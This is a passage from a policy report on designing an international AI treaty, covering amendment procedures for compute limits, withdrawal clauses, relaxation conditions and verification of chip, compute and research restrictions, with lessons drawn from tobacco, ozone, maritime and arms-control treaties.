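The global average also combined opposite trends. By 2013 adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes could also explain the increase in poorer countries, and the European Union's entry rules could explain some of the fall in Europe. If companies did move their marketing, the treaty partly shifted the harm to other countries. An AI treaty could have the same effect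 if developers released risky models from states with weak standards.

Critics answered in several ways. Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019), writing in *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment* for an alliance of groups that support the treaty, explained the result more than they refuted it. They argued that ratification achieves little unless governments pay to carry out the policies. Poorer countries were spending a cent or less per person on tobacco control, when an effective programme needed about 11 cents.

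In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) accepted the study's overall conclusion but thought it neglected the long-term value of treaties. They added that some provisions suit poor countries badly, since large packet warnings do little in India, where shops sell cigarettes singly. All three worked for a foundation that was receiving $80 million a year from Philip Morris International. They disclosed this and said the company had no control over the foundation's work, but concern about such industry ties is the reason for Article 5.3.

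The most direct challenge came from *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), which found that the treaty did reduce smoking.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, with China analysed separately |
| Main outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25 |
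| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| Treaty's starting point | 2003 | Year each country ratified |
| Overall result | No significant change | 15.5 percent fewer young smokers after ten years |
| Rich countries | Consumption fell faster | Young people's smoking rate fell more slowly |

Paraje and colleagues object that only five countries ratified in 2003, and that smoking in the 1970s is a poor guide to what would have happened decades later. The first objection is the weaker one, because Hoffman and colleagues repeated their test using the year the treaty became binding in each country and got the same result.

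The newer study's estimate of 24 million fewer young smokers is imprecise, with a range from 0.4 to 47.6 million. The study also uses data from a model that fills the gaps between surveys. Hoffman and colleagues had avoided such data because smoothing can hide sudden changes. The main result also leaves out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers. The smoking rate among under-25s in China rose from 10.7 to 13.1 percent in the decade after ratification.

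*The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures* (2025), a conference abstract, compared countries that had ratified the treaty by 2010 with countries that never ratified it. It estimates that the first group would have had 19 percent more young smokers if they had not ratified. Only 13 UN members were outside the treaty in 2019, so a few unusual countries could sway this estimate.

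The treaty most likely helped governments that were prepared to act. In the 23 countries that raised the tax share of cigarette prices by at least ten percentage points, Paraje and colleagues found 28 percent fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied. Elsewhere the figure was about 12 percent. Some of that difference is probably because the 23 governments were already determined to act.

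### Why the protocol was so slow

In 2008, governments began negotiating a protocol on smuggled and illegally made tobacco. They adopted it in Seoul on 12 November 2012, and it entered into force on 25 September 2018, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. The protocol and the convention each needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The protocol entered into force 70 months after its adoption, compared with 21 months for the convention and at most 27 for any of the ozone amendments.

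UICC's *New international protocol adopted to combat illicit trade in tobacco products* (2012) describes the protocol's central measure as a global system for tracking tobacco products. The protocol also contains rules on criminal jurisdiction and extradition, and the European Commission (2013) called its contents complex. A health ministry can often introduce larger warnings with little help, but to carry out the protocol it needs customs, police, prosecutors and the finance ministry, some of which have little interest in tobacco control. It often needs new criminal laws as well.

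The protocol still has far fewer parties than the convention. Tobacco Asia's *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight* reports that Vanuatu became the 71st party in late 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* shows that Yemen and Albania have since joined, bringing the total to 73, or 40 percent of the convention's. Ukraine has belonged to the convention for twenty years without ratifying the protocol, although Expose Tobacco Interference's *13 Years of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* puts the cost of the delay at billions of hryvnias a year.

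Joining does not guarantee much action either. In 2025, only 46 of the 69 parties due to report did so, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat. *Controlling the Supply Chain for Key Inputs to Cigarette Manufacturing* (Economics for Health, October 2026) finds that parties' controls on these inputs are limited and inconsistent. The European Union is a party, but *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the EU's own auditors concluded that fragmented enforcement was failing to stem the illegal trade.

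### Guidelines for AI safety standards

An AI treaty could set a recommended figure and a lower required one, as Article 11 does. It might recommend that developers give independent testers 60 days with a frontier model before release, and require at least 20. Guidelines would then list the dangerous abilities to test for and explain how to test for them. A government with few experts could copy the list into its own law, much as Uruguay relied on evidence gathered elsewhere.

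A government that disliked the guidelines could require 20 days of superficial testing and still comply. This matters less for tobacco, because a country that taxes cigarettes mostly protects its own people and has good reason to go beyond the minimum. The same is true of some AI standards, such as tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But a limit on training has to be in the binding text or an annex, because the state that accepts it bears the burden while much of the benefit goes to others.

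Guidelines for AI would also need updating between conferences. The parties to the tobacco treaty meet about every two years, which would be too seldom for a compute threshold, because developers can build more capable models without crossing it as training becomes more efficient. A technical body could revise the guidelines every few months, since no state would have to ratify the changes.

Drafters should be more cautious about postponing duties that involve customs, criminal law or inspections. Fourteen years after the tobacco convention's protocol was adopted, six in ten parties to the convention have still not joined it. If an AI treaty needs chip tracking to work and leaves it to a later protocol, many parties might never accept it. Including tracking in the original treaty would probably reduce the number of early members, but those that joined would have agreed to the part that makes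 the limits enforceable.

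## Deciding who may tighten, loosen or end the limits

An AI treaty could include chip tracking, inspections and a compute limit from the start and still fail because nobody could change the limit in time. Drafters have to decide who may tighten it, who may loosen it and how a state may leave. Tightening a limit too far costs companies money until someone corrects it, but loosening it too far may allow a developer to build a model that nobody can recall.

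### Five procedures, from slowest to fastest

States have changed treaty rules in at least five ways. The table gives one case of each and the number of months from the decision until it took effect.

| Procedure | Vote needed | Who is bound | Right to opt out | Real case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Adoption by a conference, then ratification by two thirds of the parties | States that ratify | Yes, by not ratifying | Nuclear material convention, 2005 | 130 |
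| Tacit acceptance | Two thirds at adoption, then too few objections to block the change | Parties that do not object | Yes, by objecting before a deadline | Ship security rules, 2002 | 19 |
| Majority vote | Two thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | All parties | No | Ozone adjustments, 2018 | 7 |
| Revision by a technical body | The body's own committee, unless two thirds of the parties object | Parties that do not object | Yes, by objecting before a deadline | Ban on meldonium in sport, 2015 | 3.5 |
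| Temporary emergency measure | None: an official decides after hearing experts | Nobody, in this case | Not needed | WHO advice on the new coronavirus, 2020 | 0 |

The 2005 amendment extended the rules on guarding nuclear material, which had covered international shipments, to material that states use and store at home. Few governments opposed it, but it needed ratification by two thirds of the parties and took until May 2016 to get it. The United States, which had pushed for the amendment, ratified only in 2015.

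States adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force because two thirds of the parties had to accept each one. Under the 1974 convention, most technical changes take effect after a set period unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A state that objects in time is not bound by the change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

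Tacit acceptance can be much faster if the drafters choose a shorter deadline. The 2005 UNESCO convention against doping gives its parties 45 days to object when the World Anti-Doping Agency changes its list of banned substances. The agency is a private foundation whose board is half government representatives and half sports officials. It added meldonium, a heart drug, to its list in September 2015, and the ban applied from 1 January 2016. The tennis player Maria Sharapova tested positive that month and said she had not seen the change. Any fast procedure carries the risk that people will miss a change, so an AI commission would need to notify every registered developer directly.

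The World Health Organization's director-general can issue recommendations on the day of a decision, as in January 2020, but they are non-binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Many governments restricted travel against that advice. An emergency cut in a compute limit would have to bind the parties to be useful.

If training became ten times more efficient each year, a fixed compute limit would become about 36 times looser in the time the ship security rules took, four times looser in the time the ozone adjustments took, and twice as loose in the time the meldonium ban took. Ratification therefore suits the treaty's aims and institutions but is too slow for its numerical limits.

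The shipping treaty's objection rule would also need changing for AI. If states with half of the world's AI computing capacity could block a change, the United States could do so alone but China could not, and China would be unlikely to accept that. Allowing states to opt out would also be a problem, because a lower compute limit would achieve little if one of the two leading states opted out, whereas a shipping rule still helps if a few states reject it.

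### What officials could change under the MIRI draft

The two versions of the MIRI draft give similar powers to a technical body but very different powers to the states above it. In both, the body's Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research, but only if the change is time-sensitive and inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs an executive council's approval.

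| | Version by Scher and colleagues | Version by If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China, which may add others | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Every council member must agree | A majority of members present and voting, if they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours |
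| Amending the main text | The council agrees by consensus, and other parties can only recommend changes | All parties must accept, but silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the council recommends the change |
| Reviewing the treaty | Conference every three years | Conference every three years |

Suppose a university publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient, and the Director-General cuts the main limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, either superpower can restore the old limit a month later by withholding approval, so a developer that expected this could wait for the old limit to return.

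In the If Anyone Builds It version, the council can meet with ten of its fifteen members, so six votes could keep the cut in place against the wishes of both superpowers. This makes deadlock less likely but gives the United States and China a strong reason not to join. Under the same version, parties accept an amendment by staying silent, but any one of them can defeat it by objecting within 90 days.

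The power to change research limits is wider than the power to change FLOP limits. A research division, to which each party sends a representative, sorts restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the division can also modify the definition of restricted research. A lower FLOP limit affects a small number of developers with large clusters, but a new definition could make the daily work of thousands of researchers illegal. They would need to know exactly when it applied and what it covered.

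Both versions leave two gaps in the emergency power. They do not restrict it to tightening limits, so a Director-General could raise a limit for thirty days, long enough for a company with a large cluster to finish a training run. They also do not stop the Director-General from reissuing a change when it lapses, so a temporary change could become permanent. Drafters could close both gaps with one sentence allowing only stricter limits and only one renewal.

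### The European Commission's unused power

The European Union's AI Act already delegates the revision of its compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to the European Commission. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months or revoke the Commission's power.

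The Commission does not appear to have used the power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models seemed likely to exceed it within months.

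Over the same period, legislators amended the AI Act through the ordinary procedure in about eight months, while the quicker procedure for changing the threshold went unused. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). Parliament adopted them in June 2026, and the Commission's *Article 51* page includes them in its text of the Act as of 27 July. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

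The evidence supports changing the threshold in either direction. Developers now use much more compute, so the Commission could raise the threshold to keep it at the frontier. But training has also become more efficient, so the Commission could lower it, because a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match one that used more in 2023. The term "state of the art" does not make clear which consideration matters more. An AI treaty should give its technical body a clearer aim, such as keeping the permitted capability constant, and a deadline. For example, the treaty could require the body to either change the limit every six months or publish its reasons for leaving it alone.

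### Three objections to delegation, and what the replies cost

Governments worry first about sovereignty. A parliament that ratifies a limit of 10^24 FLOP may find two years later that foreign officials have cut it to 10^22, which it would never have accepted. Drafters can bound the officials' discretion, for example by letting the technical body move the limit only between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, and by no more than a factor of three every six months. Each parliament would then know the worst case before it voted.

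If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, the body could nearly keep up under these bounds by cutting the limit ninefold each year. But it would reach the floor of 10^21 after a little over three years, and would then have to ask the parties to lower it. It would also be too slow if a single discovery made training ten times more efficient overnight. Tighter bounds would reassure parliaments more, but the body would reach the limits of its authority sooner.

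A body given power over the limits may also come under the control of those it is supposed to restrain. AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier training, and powerful states can pressure the officials they fund. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, head of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), before his term ended. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

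Both versions of the MIRI draft let the executive council recall the Director-General, and neither lists the grounds for doing so. A treaty could instead allow removal only for stated misconduct, which would make it harder to dismiss a Director-General for political reasons but also for poor judgement. An independent panel could review both the dismissal and the technical decisions. It would need access to the evidence behind a change, some of which would be commercially secret or dangerous to publish. Review also takes time, so an emergency cut to the limits should apply while the panel considers it, even though a company may lose months of work to a decision that the panel later overturns.

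A third worry is deadlock. The ozone treaty had one of the best records of any treaty, yet its parties failed in November 2003 to agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and had to call an extraordinary meeting to settle the matter in March 2004. A council of two rivals would probably deadlock more often, because each could hold up a technical decision to win concessions elsewhere, such as tariff relief.

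Voting by blocs makes it harder for one state to block a decision. Suppose the five states with the largest AI industries form one bloc, all other parties form another, and a change needs a majority in each. Three of the five could then outvote either the United States or China, but those two might refuse to join on such terms. Drafters could limit that risk by using the bloc vote only to extend an emergency cut for six months, and requiring both superpowers to agree before it becomes permanent. This would still leave some room for abuse, since a state that was behind could gather votes for a cut that mostly hurt the leader.

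### When courts will not apply the change

A technical body's decision may also lack legal force in the states that must carry it out. The main American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the methyl bromide exemptions.

The ozone treaty's phase-out of methyl bromide exempted uses that the parties accepted as critical. In March 2004 they accepted American uses of 8,942 tonnes, with at most 7,659 tonnes to come from new production or imports. They also decided that each country should take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should first have subtracted American stocks, which seem to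 have been at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005.

The judges ruled that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. They described the clause on critical uses as an agreement to agree, and the later decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce in negotiations. They gave the analogy of a treaty to save fuel that the United States had ratified with Germany and France. If the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed.

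The judges also saw a constitutional problem with treating the decisions as law, because either Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or it had allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They read the statute in a way that avoided the question. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), a journal note on the case, classifies these doubts as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post by international lawyers on the blog Opinio Juris, questions whether such decisions are only political commitments.

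The ruling does not cover the ozone adjustments, which change the treaty's timetable. Congress had accepted those in advance by defining the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments adopted by the parties. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this arrangement without ruling on whether it was constitutional. The president may still follow the parties' decisions within existing law, since the ruling mainly prevents others from forcing the government to do so.

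For an AI treaty, this could create a gap between what the United States owes other states and what American companies must do. Suppose the technical body cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and a company in Texas then starts a run of 5 × 10^23. If American law contains only the original limit, a federal court would probably not stop the run, although the United States would be breaking the treaty.

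Congress could close the gap in several ways:

- It could accept future changes in advance, as it did with the ozone adjustments. This is the quickest method but the most exposed to a constitutional challenge. Congress can also take its acceptance back. For methyl bromide, it barred the EPA from imposing a stricter timetable than the one in force on 21 October 1998.
- It could write the permitted range into the statute and make the technical body's figure apply within that range. The Senate would have consented to every possible limit, which should weaken the constitutional objection but may not remove it.
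- It could authorise an American agency to adopt each new limit as a domestic regulation. This is the safest method legally. It is also slow, since the EPA needed about nine months after the parties' decision to finish its rule on methyl bromide.

An emergency cut that lasts thirty days would expire long before an ordinary American regulation took effect. The implementing law would therefore have to let an agency order a temporary halt immediately and hear objections afterwards. Other countries face similar problems. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, ruled in 2009 that parliament may transfer powers to the European Union only within sufficiently definite limits. Changing the definition of prohibited research would be even harder where violations are crimes, because courts generally expect criminal law to be clear in advance.

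### Conditions for loosening the limits

States may be more willing to accept strict limits if they know how the limits could end. A relaxation condition allows the limits to be loosened once it is met. Finke judges seven approaches to such conditions by four standards. One is accuracy, which means that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. Another is verifiability, which means that there is little room for argument about whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty the parties keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

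| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty kept | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
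| Agreeing the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and a society more able to cope with AI, does best on accuracy, but nobody has a good way to measure it. For example, Finke describes one attempt to measure how well a model resists misuse. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have loosened its limits too early.

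The absence of incidents probably deserves a lower rating for accuracy than Finke gives it. A period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, because the limits may have prevented the incidents. Finke acknowledges that someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. The high rating for verifiability is doubtful too, since investigators may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

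Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions, including a record of solved problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, monitored global project. These are sensible aims, but using them as a legal test would allow endless dispute, because a government that wanted to keep its rivals restrained could always deny that a consensus existed.

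Finke therefore proposes to settle the conditions later:

1. The limits apply from the start.
2. The parties set up an organisation that spends the first five years drafting relaxation conditions. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If the parties agree on the conditions, the treaty's next phase follows them.
4. If they do not agree, they may extend the limits for two more years or end the treaty.
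5. Any party may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

Finke's treaty would impose restrictions first and decide later when to lift them, whereas the Vienna ozone convention postponed restrictions until scientists knew more. Restricting first is better for a technology that may become dangerous during the research.

If the treaty lapses after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, any party that wants to resume development only has to refuse. Companies would expect the limits to end and buy chips in advance, which Finke recognises as a general problem with fixed terms. On the day a limit of 10^24 FLOP ended, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could start a training run a thousand times larger and, with the chips running at full speed, finish it in about four months.

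The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a safer arrangement. Its drafters gave it a first term of 25 years, partly because some states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever. But the conference at the end of that term could choose only between extending the treaty for one or more fixed periods and extending it indefinitely. A majority of the parties could decide, and in 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could offer the same choice after five years. It could also require any loosening to happen in steps, such as a threefold increase in the limit every six months with safety tests in between. Some governments would find such a treaty harder to accept than one with an expiry date, because they could not be sure the limits would end after five years.

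### Is four months the right notice period?

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The notice period should let the parties leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but one frontier facility took about four, so Finke chooses the shorter figure.

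This works only if the parties detect construction on its first day. If they detect it after two months and give notice immediately, they remain bound for two months after the data centre opens. With 10,000 H100s, the outsider could go well past a limit of 10^24 FLOP before any party was free to respond.

Construction time also matters less when the limit is low. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to the compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower, and an outsider could reach it with 100 H100s in an existing building. No plausible notice period would protect the parties against that, so they would have to rely on controlling the supply of chips.

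The remaining parties need notice for a different reason: they want time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its departure. A state that leaves with its data centres intact does not have to build anything, so with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP about a month after its notice expired. The others would therefore have roughly five months from the announcement before the run was finished. If the United States left with a lead of seven months, China could not catch up in that time, so a short notice period protects the leading state more than its rivals.

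Scher and colleagues require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that time it must place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. This would protect the remaining parties very well if the state complied. But a government that was leaving because it feared a rival's AI would be the least likely to give up its own chips first.

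No single period can serve both purposes well, but drafters could avoid the conflict by giving parties a way to respond without leaving. The naval treaties of the 1930s did this with an escalator clause. The London treaty of 1936 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan refused to join and would not disclose its plans. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States agreed under the clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, and they stayed in the treaty.

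An AI treaty could similarly let its commission raise the compute limit for all parties once the commission had good evidence that an outsider had exceeded it. The parties could then respond within weeks without leaving the treaty, and inspections would continue, so the notice period for leaving could be a year. But raising the limit would move every party closer to the danger it was supposed to prevent. The clause should therefore allow only the increase needed to match the outsider, and the increase should lapse if the outsider stops.

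### How exit helps states join and weakens their commitment

A withdrawal clause can make a government willing to join a treaty it would otherwise reject. In an invented example, a government expects to gain 10 units from an AI treaty if all goes well, but sees a 20 percent chance that an outsider will overtake it while it is bound, in which case it would lose 100. Without an exit, its expected result is a loss of 12, so it stays out. If a withdrawal clause would cut the possible loss from 100 to 20, the expected result becomes a gain of 4, and it joins.

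But the other parties have the same clause. If the government thinks they may leave whenever it suits them, the treaty is worth less to it. If the gain falls from 10 to 4, the expected result becomes a loss of 0.8, and the government stays out again. The clause therefore has to allow parties to leave in a real emergency without making it easy at other times.

Barbara Koremenos's research on treaty design suggests that states do think about this. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a limited duration. Koremenos later studied notice periods in 86 agreements with Allison Nau. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice. These comparisons show what states usually accept but not which periods work best, and few of the agreements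 concern a technology that changes within months.

Arms control treaties give a rough idea of what the clauses achieve.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | How it ended or lost a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, no reason needed | Japan's notice ended it for every party |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months, with reasons | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
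| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months, with reasons | Expired in February 2026 |

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. Many states still do not accept that North Korea left the treaty legally. The dispute made little practical difference, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should specify that a suspended notice lapses and that the full period starts again.

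The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Like a compute limit, it required each side to give up a possible military advantage, including in technology that did not yet exist. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, he argued that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. He did not accuse Russia of a violation. The United States followed the withdrawal procedure exactly and left six months later. The procedure allowed an orderly exit but did not require proof that the reasons were good. The day after the United States left, Russia responded by abandoning START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads.

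New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, shows the risk of a firm end date. The two governments used its only extension in early 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although no clause allowed this, and the treaty expired three years later without a ratified replacement. A notice period for withdrawal does little good if a party can stop cooperating without giving notice. An AI treaty should therefore treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a notice of withdrawal, which would start the notice period and give the other parties time to prepare.

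Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not solve the problem. Finke would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause usually cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN replied that it could not leave without the consent of all the other parties. But a government convinced that its survival is at stake will probably resume training whether or not the treaty permits it. Without a withdrawal clause, that government would have no reason to announce its decision in advance, so the other parties would lose the warning that a clause would give them.

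Scher and colleagues mention physical barriers to withdrawal as an alternative. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either government shut the other's down permanently, or chips could require regular approval from several states to keep working. These devices would make a sudden exit much less rewarding. They would also let a rival disable computers that hospitals and banks rely on, so neither government is likely to accept them until it trusts the other far more than it does now.

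## Detecting and answering violations

A state that secretly violates a treaty gives the other parties no warning, whereas withdrawal gives them some. To deal with a secret violation, they have to detect the act, show that the treaty's text forbids it, settle who may declare a breach, and impose a consequence. Exact wording helps most with showing that the text forbids the act.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of each country's territory and facing outward, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The joint commission that heard complaints could not rule on the dispute. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons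 while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) considers the Krasnoyarsk radar the only one of many alleged Soviet arms control violations that was not open to reasonable dispute. Even here the treaty's wording was imprecise, because "periphery" has no exact width. The Soviet Union had already built similar radars up to 400 kilometres inside its border, and some observers thought the lack of an American reaction had encouraged it to build further inland. A limit of 100 kilometres would have settled whether the earlier radars were legal, but it would not have helped anyone find them or given the American government the will to object.

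Exact rules are also of little use if other states cannot observe what the rules refer to. In the 1980s a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked each planned test of space-based missile defences against detailed internal rules. Many tests passed because the equipment had too little power to work as a real weapon, but outsiders could not always see this. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A compute limit has a similar weakness, since nobody can count FLOP from outside a data centre.

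Drafters can partly avoid this problem by writing exact duties to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate with verification itself a violation. If a party must admit inspectors within 24 hours but keeps them out for a week, the other parties can prove that breach without knowing what was in the building.

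### Matching rules to evidence

Each kind of rule needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence is much easier to collect.

| Rule | Main evidence | Ready now? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all advanced chips and large clusters | Factory records, a chip register, inspectors' counts | Yes, if states grant access | Chips sold before the register began |
| Keep training below a compute limit | Inspectors on site, power and network measurements, repeats of declared work | Inspectors yes, most technical checks no | Accounting for all the computing time |
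| Run no hidden data centres | Satellite images, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers | Yes | Small sites |
| Stop models that fail a danger test | Secure tests, proof that the tested model is the one in use | Partly | Tests that miss abilities |
| Do no prohibited research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors, code review | Partly | Small experiments |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and studied how states could oversee the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Verifiers would have to confirm that operators have described their declared work accurately and that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, either to monitor the data passing between chips or to measure physical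 signs such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Technical methods could eventually give stronger assurance, but for now a determined state could probably get around them.

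Physical inspection can replace some of the missing technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. But engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring device within two years and add it to existing chips. With minor changes to current equipment, operators could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

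Verifiers can also ask an operator to declare its computing work, and can then repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, and the declared work accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little time is left for a violation. Both sides would first have to build computers that neither could use to steal the other's secrets.

A strict compute limit makes this accounting harder. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. The operator has to account for at least 96 percent of those operations to rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the whole month's computation would fall far short of a violation, so inspectors could tolerate larger gaps if they added up the unexplained operations from month to month.

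Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that the search for hidden sites would be the first form of enforcement to fail if violators needed fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This detection limit is fairly reassuring under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but not under one of 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could reach in little more than a day.

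Sales records can reveal more than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million advanced chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If 100,000 of these performed like H100s, they could form a thousand clusters, each able to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. A register that tracked every new chip from the factory would stop this stock from growing, so the parties would have to search for hidden chips mainly when the treaty began.

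### Why a research ban is harder to verify

Large training runs need many chips, but the research behind them often does not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

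Verifiers would have two advantages. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would at some point need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful. Second, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when several disappear from public work.

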